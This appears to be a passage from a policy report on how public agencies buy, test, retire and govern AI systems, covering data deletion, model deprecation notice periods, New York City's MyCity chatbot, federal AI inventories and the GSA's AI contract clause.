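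Before step 5, the agency should run the old software one last time on the letters it will use to test the replacement. This run can serve as the final robustness assessment that ISO's draft recommends, and it may not be possible later. In October 2026, a customer on OpenAI's developer forum was looking for archived outputs, logs and benchmark data from an old version of GPT-3.5.

### Deleting data while keeping records

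Data protection law generally requires the agency to delete personal data it no longer needs, but an appeal or audit may depend on the same data. The agency can avoid much of this conflict by deciding separately, for each kind of record, whether to keep it and who should hold it.

| Record | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Original letters | The agency keeps them in its case files under its usual rules, and the supplier deletes its copies |
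| Output, software version, settings and staff action for each letter | The agency keeps them until the periods for appeals and audits have ended |
| Test results and incident log | The agency keeps them for use with the replacement, and removes names once appeals are over |
| Fine-tuned model | The supplier seals one copy if a dispute may require it, and deletes the rest |
| Supplier's training sets, search indexes and backups | The supplier deletes them after the agency has checked the export |

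Suppose claimants have a year to appeal and an appeal can take 18 months. A letter that the software misread on its last day could still matter 30 months later. The agency should therefore keep the logs for at least that long, which is five times the AI Act's six-month minimum. If a court case or audit is still open then, the agency should keep the relevant records until it ends. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets an organisation refuse to erase data it needs for legal claims, but this doesn't justify keeping every letter in case someone sues.

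The agency usually can't archive a model that another company hosts. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic commits to preserving the weights of retired models (the numbers that training produced) and hopes to make past models available again "at some point", but a claimant with an appeal next spring can't rely on that. The software has to log each output immediately, because the agency may be unable to reproduce it later.

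#### What a model keeps after deletion

Deleting training files doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. A simple average works the same way. If three claimants pay rents of $900, $1,100 and $1,300, the average is $1,100, and it stays $1,100 after someone deletes all three records. Anyone who knows the average and the first two rents can still work out the third:

*3 × 1,100 − 900 − 1,100 = 1,300*

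A language model has billions of such numbers, and each training letter may have shifted many of them slightly. Usually nobody can recover a particular letter from them, but language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text.

The surest remedy is to delete the fine-tuned model and return to the base model, which was not trained on the agency's letters. That is easy if the supplier kept a separate fine-tuned version for the agency. If it used the letters to train a model shared by all its customers, it would have to retrain that model without them. Researchers are working on "unlearning" methods, which need less computation than retraining and adjust a trained model to remove the influence of chosen examples, but it is hard to verify that no influence remains. The first contract should therefore forbid the supplier to train shared models on the agency's letters.

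A deletion certificate can show who deleted which files, from which systems and when, but it can't prove that no other copy exists. The agency gets better evidence if the supplier stores the letters encrypted and the agency controls the key. The agency can then destroy the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including the backups, but doesn't affect any copy that the supplier decrypted and saved elsewhere.

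To check whether a supplier's later products draw on the agency's data, the agency could include a few invented letters with unusual names in the data it gives the supplier. If a later product can supply details from those letters, the supplier has kept them or trained on them. Failure to supply those details is only weak evidence that the supplier did neither, because a model can learn from a letter without being able to recite it.

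### How much notice developers give

A supplier that builds on another company's model depends on that company's timetable for retiring it. The periods below come from the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements.

| Company | Published rule | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models and 3 for specialised ones; previews may get about 2 weeks | GPT-5: 6 months; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 3 months |
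| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Microsoft | Retirement usually 18 months after launch, with a notice at least 60 days before | GPT-4o (May 2024 version): replaced automatically in March 2026 on the standard service |
| Google | Date announced once the next stable version is out | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days |

Vendors can shorten their published notice periods. Anthropic promised at least six months' notice in an older copy of its policy, *Model Deprecations*. OpenAI allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but its retirement list gives no reason for halving the notice period for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Staff who use a chat product directly may get even less time. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove four models from ChatGPT on 13 February.

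Sixty days is barely enough to change the model within an existing contract. The agency might need three weeks to collect and label test letters, three to test the new model and adjust its instructions, two to run both models in parallel and two to switch over. That comes to 70 days. If the agency always keeps a labelled test set ready, it would need only 49.

Sixty days is far too short for buying a new product. Under EU procurement rules, bidders normally get at least 30 days to answer an open electronic tender, and the buyer must then wait at least 10 more days between announcing the winner and signing. The whole process might realistically take ten months: two to write the requirement, four for the tender and award, and four for installation, acceptance and parallel running. Of the periods in the table, only Microsoft's 18 months would be long enough, and only for a customer who starts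 using the model early. Microsoft closes a model to new customers after 12 months, so a customer who joins just before then may have only six months left.

Microsoft's customers also get much less than the 18 months to test the replacement. They can try it from about 90 days before the old model retires in the commercial cloud, but from only about 30 days before in Azure Government, a separate cloud for US public bodies. An agency that must keep claimants' letters in the government cloud could start earlier by testing invented letters in the commercial one. Microsoft does not extend retirement dates for individual customers.

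Providers also differ in what happens on the retirement date. Anthropic rejects requests to a retired model, so software that depends on it stops working. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that it was sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to a successor, eight weeks after making the older model generally available. A replacement model may drop a data field or write longer summaries without causing an error message (news.baeke.info, 2026, describing Microsoft's migration advice). Microsoft lets customers of its standard service choose between an automatic upgrade and a stop. The agency should choose the stop if staff are ready to sort the mail, because they will notice a stop sooner than a silent change.

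The agency can't change a developer's timetable, but it can ask bidders for their model's earliest retirement date. Anthropic, for example, lists 22 September 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Claude Opus 5.5. A three-year contract will probably outlast any model on offer today, so the contract should require the supplier to have a tested replacement ready before the first model is retired.

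### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. On 29 March 2024, the news organisations THE CITY (2024) and The Markup reported that its answers encouraged businesses to break the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot's advice would have led employers to take a cut of workers' tips, and it wrongly told shops that they could refuse cash.

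The city kept the chatbot online, Offenhartz (2024) reported a few days later in *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*. The city added disclaimers and improved some answers. In March 2025 it extended the chatbot to cover government services in general.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) found that the problems had continued. The chatbot could refuse a question and then answer it in detail when an auditor asked again. Changing the word order or writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also affected the response. The city's technology office told the auditors it had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing.

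The auditors and the office also disagreed about the numbers. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported the negative ratings as 71 per cent of all ratings, while the office reported them as about 2.25 per cent of all responses. Neither figure measures how many answers were wrong, because users chose whether to rate them. The office also claimed more than 95 per cent accuracy, but the auditors calculated 84.8 to 92.7 per cent for August when they counted every question asked. A contract that requires a system to be retired after repeated failure should specify which answers count and who checks them.

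In late January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, named the chatbot as a possible budget saving. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. His spokesperson told The Markup that a member of his transition team had seen the two newsrooms' reporting and brought it to him. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down, about 22 months after the first reports and less than two weeks after the mayor's announcement.

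The city could act so quickly partly because the information was already on its other websites, whereas the benefits agency would have to sort 10,000 letters a month. In its closure notice, the city wrote that the "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to NYC.gov. That wording would not alert an employer who had followed the chatbot's advice on tips. If the city had limited the beta test to one year, an official would have had to decide in September 2024, six months after the first reports, whether to continue the chatbot.

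## Judging whether purchasing requirements work

A robustness requirement can fail because the buyer leaves it out of the contract, the supplier doesn't comply, or compliance doesn't make the system more robust. Researchers and auditors have documented buyers' behaviour fairly well, but suppliers' behaviour much less. The main recent studies of US public purchasing did not measure whether systems became more robust.

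### Whether buyers apply the requirements

Public bodies acquire many AI tools without a tender in which they could set requirements. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They concluded that cities get most of their AI outside the standard tender process. Staff buy cheap subscriptions on a government payment card, accept free or donated tools, or join a contract that another government has already negotiated. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. A robustness clause in a city's standard tender has no effect on AI acquired in these ways, and in some cities the IT department learns of such purchases only afterwards, if at all.

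Formal reviews had gaps too. IT staff usually checked security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems, but did not typically ask about distribution shift. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers with the supplier. Cities also had to sign a contract before trying a paywalled system, and they rarely renegotiated after problems appeared.

The sample of seven cities is small and skewed towards large ones, and Johnson and colleagues did not count how many purchases went through each route. Practice may also have improved since 2024. Three of the cities had already set up a separate AI review, which can cover free tools as well as tenders.

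Federal agencies have similar problems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, studied 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies and read 44 contracts and agreements signed between 2018 and 2025. The sample is not representative, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) shows how agencies lose the ability to test. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities plan for natural disasters. It used an existing contract to save time, but could not require the supplier to test the product after the award. The military's Maven programme, which finds potential targets in images, started without clear requirements, and officials could not hold suppliers to weekly deliverables. Officials are now adding performance requirements to follow-on contracts.

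FEMA also used a model that assessed storm and flood damage from aerial images. Staff noticed that it was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to make errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but did not record the problem for colleagues elsewhere, and FEMA kept the supplier for another 12 months. None of the four agencies required staff to record such lessons. GAO recommended that they do so, and all four have since agreed.

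#### The minimum practices for high-impact AI

The best figures concern OMB's minimum practices, because agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory. More than 85 per cent of those in operation lacked some of the required information about risk. Nobody outside an agency can tell from an empty field whether the agency tested the system. Agencies also first published these inventories before the 3 April 2026 deadline for adopting the practices, so the gaps do not show that they missed it.

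Figures for the previous year need similar care. OMB gave agencies up to a year longer to meet the practices for 206 uses, and ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) puts non-compliance at 91 per cent. That implies a total of about 226 risky uses, but Brookings counts 351, which would make the share 59 per cent. The smaller total may come from an early version of the inventory, since BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* notes that the consolidated report left out the Transportation and Education departments. Agencies given extensions may also have done some of the work already, since they cited particular difficulties such as arranging independent evaluations.

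After the April deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. The answers and updated inventories in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* varied widely:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed all nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses in operation; withdrew four others |
| Labor | Reported that its one high-impact use complied |
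| NASA | Reported proper safeguards for its one high-impact use, but listed monitoring as in progress and the independent review as unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Had not met every practice for its one high-impact use in operation; relabelled another use as not high-impact |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its high-impact uses in operation |
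| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Gave no answer and posted no updated inventory |

Veterans Affairs affects the totals most because it reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses (Government Executive, 2026). Its completed fields are a good sign, but they don't show how well the systems performed.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report waivers, which were rare. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, which waived the independent review of a document search tool that it didn't class as high-impact. The low number is weak evidence of compliance, because an agency can more easily avoid the required practices by deciding that a use is not high-impact. Agencies decided this for 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact. Including those uses would make the high-impact category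 a quarter larger.

Many of these agencies reasoned that the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, argues that it would be easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision at all. That test would cover more systems and leave less room for argument. For the benefits agency, it would clearly include software that only sets the order in which staff read letters.

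### Whether suppliers comply

Most evidence about suppliers comes from their customers. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that suppliers had refused to provide accuracy figures by demographic group, or to say whether they would train models on the city's data. The supplier of a gunshot detector gave one city no performance results and no advice on how to measure performance, so the staff devised their own measures. Other suppliers were more open. One disclosed the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city then avoided using them in conditions where they were inaccurate.

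Johnson and colleagues did not interview suppliers, and employees may remember refusals better than routine cooperation. Kuehnert and colleagues examined disclosure forms, over half of which gave no performance results. These forms are firmer evidence because the researchers could read the answers themselves, but they show only whether suppliers disclosed results, not whether their products met a promised limit.

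Calculating a compliance rate would require both contracts with measurable limits and test results for each product. Where a contract has no such limit, as in Maven's early agreements, a supplier can't breach it however badly the product performs. The lack of recorded breaches is therefore not reassuring. GSA's clause has been in force only since 19 October 2026, too recently to judge how well contractors follow it.

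### Whether systems become more robust

GAO, Brookings, and Johnson and colleagues studied how public bodies buy and govern AI. None of them tested systems before and after a buyer introduced a robustness requirement. A before-and-after comparison could still mislead, because products often improve anyway. For example, Epic's second sepsis model was better than its first, but hospitals' contract terms may not have contributed to the improvement.

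A better study would include buyers without the requirement. Suppose that agencies adopt a robustness requirement for letter software, and over the next year its error rate on poor scans falls from 12 to 7 per cent. At similar agencies without the requirement, the rate falls from 12 to 9 per cent. The estimated effect is the difference between the two falls:

*(12 − 7) − (12 − 9) = 2 percentage points*

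A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 5 points to the requirement. The estimate of 2 is right only if both groups would have improved equally without the requirement. That is doubtful if agencies choose whether to adopt it, because those that adopt it probably have better technical staff. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing similar contracts signed shortly before and after GSA's clause took effect, provided they test every product on the same private set of inputs.

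Such a study should also count the products that agencies reject. A requirement can help a buyer by keeping weak software out, even if no supplier improves anything. In January 2023, for example, Veterans Affairs dropped a system that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses. Before it went into production, officials had decided that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. GAO found that the officials did not record what they had learned, although the department had several other AI projects for suicide prevention.

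### What security purchasing schemes can teach

Two US schemes already make security a condition of selling to the government. FedRAMP, created in 2011, assesses cloud services against a common set of security controls, so one agency can reuse another's assessment. Providers must then keep reporting on their security. CMMC, which the Pentagon began adding to contracts on 10 November 2025, checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive information. Some contractors assess themselves, while others need an outside assessor.

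CMMC's history shows the risk of relying on suppliers' own declarations. Before CMMC, defence contractors already had to follow the underlying security rules, but the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that they did not do so consistently. Buyers need checking too, since FedRAMP was mandatory but 15 of 24 agencies told GAO in 2019 that they did not always use it. AI buyers can copy these schemes' outside assessments, continued reporting and rule that a supplier without the required evidence can't win the contract.

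Reusing another agency's assessment works less well for robustness than for cloud security. A cloud service that encrypts stored files does so for every customer, but letter-processing software that works for an agency with mostly typed English mail may fail at one that receives handwritten Vietnamese letters. Agencies could share the results of attacks on a particular model version, evidence about its training data and records of the supplier's past updates, but each would still have to test accuracy on its own inputs. A chatbot's FedRAMP authorisation is evidence about the security of the cloud service and does not show whether the chatbot answers correctly.

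The effects of the security schemes are also hard to measure. A company that improves its monitoring may discover and report more breaches, so a rising count can be a sign of better security. Robustness is easier to measure because a buyer can run the same test on two products and compare their errors.

### How suppliers' objections changed GSA's clause

The argument over GSA's clause documents unusually well what suppliers will and won't accept. The June 2026 draft drew more than 75 comments, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, objected to being responsible for models it does not control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia worried that the draft would impose duties on publishers of open models who never receive government data.

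Both complaints are reasonable. The platform company can't see how the developer trained the model, and the developer can't see how the agency uses it. But if the clause excused both companies, only the agency would be responsible for testing the two together.

Contractors also argued that they lacked the power to comply. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents companies selling to the government, pointed out that most contractors use a model on its developer's standard terms and can't force the developer to disclose anything. It asked GSA to excuse contractors when a developer refuses to cooperate and to require only "commercially reasonable efforts" to get information from developers.

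ACT (2026), a trade association for small technology companies, objected to the definition of a material change, which included "any modification that could affect the trustworthiness, security, or operational integrity" of the contract. Modern software can change many times a day, often automatically, and ACT said that collecting and reporting every change was technically infeasible. It also wanted GSA to describe its tests when the parties sign the contract, because suppliers would otherwise raise their prices to cover the risk of failing an unknown test.

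GSA accepted some of these objections and rejected others:

| Objection to the June draft | Final clause | Consequence for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| It could cover AI that contractors use only internally | Does not apply to purely internal use | Little |
| It should exclude language models built into commercial products | Covers them if the model is a material feature | Agencies keep their testing rights |
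| "Material change" is too broad | Requires notice only of changes that materially worsen bias, safeguards, performance or truthfulness | Agencies hear about fewer updates |
| Duties reach developers that never handle government data | Flow-down covers only subcontractors that handle it | Many model developers have no duty |
| Contractors can't compel developers | Several duties require only "reasonable" or "best" efforts, but the contractor remains responsible | Weaker promises on access to new versions |
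| The "unbiased AI principles" are unworkable | The list is gone, but contractors must supply related documents on request | Little |
| The clause should not override all commercial terms | Still overrides conflicting terms | Suppliers can't use their standard terms to block tests |

Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final text includes changes some industry groups had requested. A GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency was "thoughtfully integrating stakeholder feedback". Neither statement links each change to a particular comment, so GSA may have made some of them for other reasons.

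ACT was right that no supplier could usefully report every software change, but the final wording requires too little reporting. Requiring notice of every component change, as Abraham and Bucknall propose, would have been a workable compromise.

Agencies can address ACT's complaint about undisclosed tests by disclosing everything about the tests except the items. ACT acknowledged that suppliers might build models to pass a specific test if they knew the items.

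### Other objections

#### Cost to small suppliers

Testing costs much the same whether the contract is large or small. A supplier that spends $50,000 on tests and documents would use up 25 per cent of a $200,000 contract but 0.25 per cent of a $20 million one. CMMC has the same problem, since the Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small company about $100,000 every three years, not counting the security work itself.

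An agency can reduce the burden by paying for the acceptance test, accepting a test report written for another buyer when the conditions match, and asking for less evidence when errors do little harm. It can't remove the burden entirely, because if nobody pays to test the letter software, claimants will discover its errors when their eviction notices go unread.

#### Weak bargaining power

A city has little leverage over a large developer, and it can lose that leverage after signing a contract. Employees told Johnson and colleagues that suppliers had added AI features to software the city already used, some of them hard to switch off. Pooling demand should help, and the GovAI Coalition's hundreds of member agencies already use common forms and contract terms. But even large buyers should not expect to get everything they ask for. GSA buys for the whole federal government and still settled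 for "reasonable efforts" on several points.

Some of the weakness comes from buyers' own rules. One city required its IT director to approve every AI purchase. When a supplier told her that basic performance information was "proprietary", she refused to buy the product. Reviewers in other cities found similar problems but had no power to stop the purchases, many of which went ahead. A public body can fix this by giving its reviewer a veto, which doesn't require the supplier's agreement.

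#### Lack of expert staff

The most serious objection to purchasing requirements is that they achieve little if nobody can check the results. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed reported limited access to technical experts. At Veterans Affairs, staff buying AI to help assess benefit claims struggled to decide how to compare bids. One city's privacy manager asked Johnson and colleagues how she was supposed to know whether a supplier's performance figure was good. Brookings found that the federal government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025.

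The Defense Department has similar difficulties despite its size. GAO's *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026) found workforce problems in the office in charge of responsible AI and recommended that it address them.

Agencies can share some of the expertise. One statistician could design an acceptance test for twenty benefits offices, and a central team could write the hidden-instruction attacks. Each office would still need caseworkers to label its letters and decide which errors matter, but caseworkers already know how to do this. An agency that can find neither a statistician nor a tester should use AI only where staff check every output.

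#### Paperwork in place of testing

A supplier or agency can complete every form without learning whether the system works. The inventory entry "testing completed" would be true of a test on ten easy letters. Better forms have fields for the date, the model version, the number of cases, the conditions and the score. Someone who has run the test can add these details in a few extra minutes, but they are hard to fill in honestly without a test. Documents can also tell the next buyer about a known weakness to test for, and FEMA's staff could have recorded one for their colleagues.

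#### Conflicting national rules

A company that sells in several countries may have to meet different requirements from each government. According to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, GSA's June draft required contractors to certify whether they had configured a model to comply with foreign laws or policies. A supplier that had adapted its model for the EU's AI Act might have had to explain this to American customers. GSA also prefers American models.

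The conflict is smaller for robustness than for neutrality or national origin. Neither the AI Act nor the US federal rules set a required robustness score, and problems such as crooked scans are the same in Europe and the US, so a supplier can run one set of tests and report the results in two formats. The supplier still has to pay for the extra documents, but buyers could lower that cost by accepting equivalent evidence from abroad.

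#### Slower adoption

Leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, by which time the product may be out of date. More requirements could lengthen the delay. OMB introduced an earlier version of the minimum practices in March 2024, yet agencies reported 69 per cent more AI uses in 2025 than in 2024. About 400 of the roughly 1,500 additional uses came from NASA, mainly because it changed what it reported. The practices did not stop adoption from growing, but they may have slowed it.

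FEMA's shortcut shows what an agency can lose by avoiding a new contract. Maven's officials found a better way to save time. They gave several suppliers small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger purchases.
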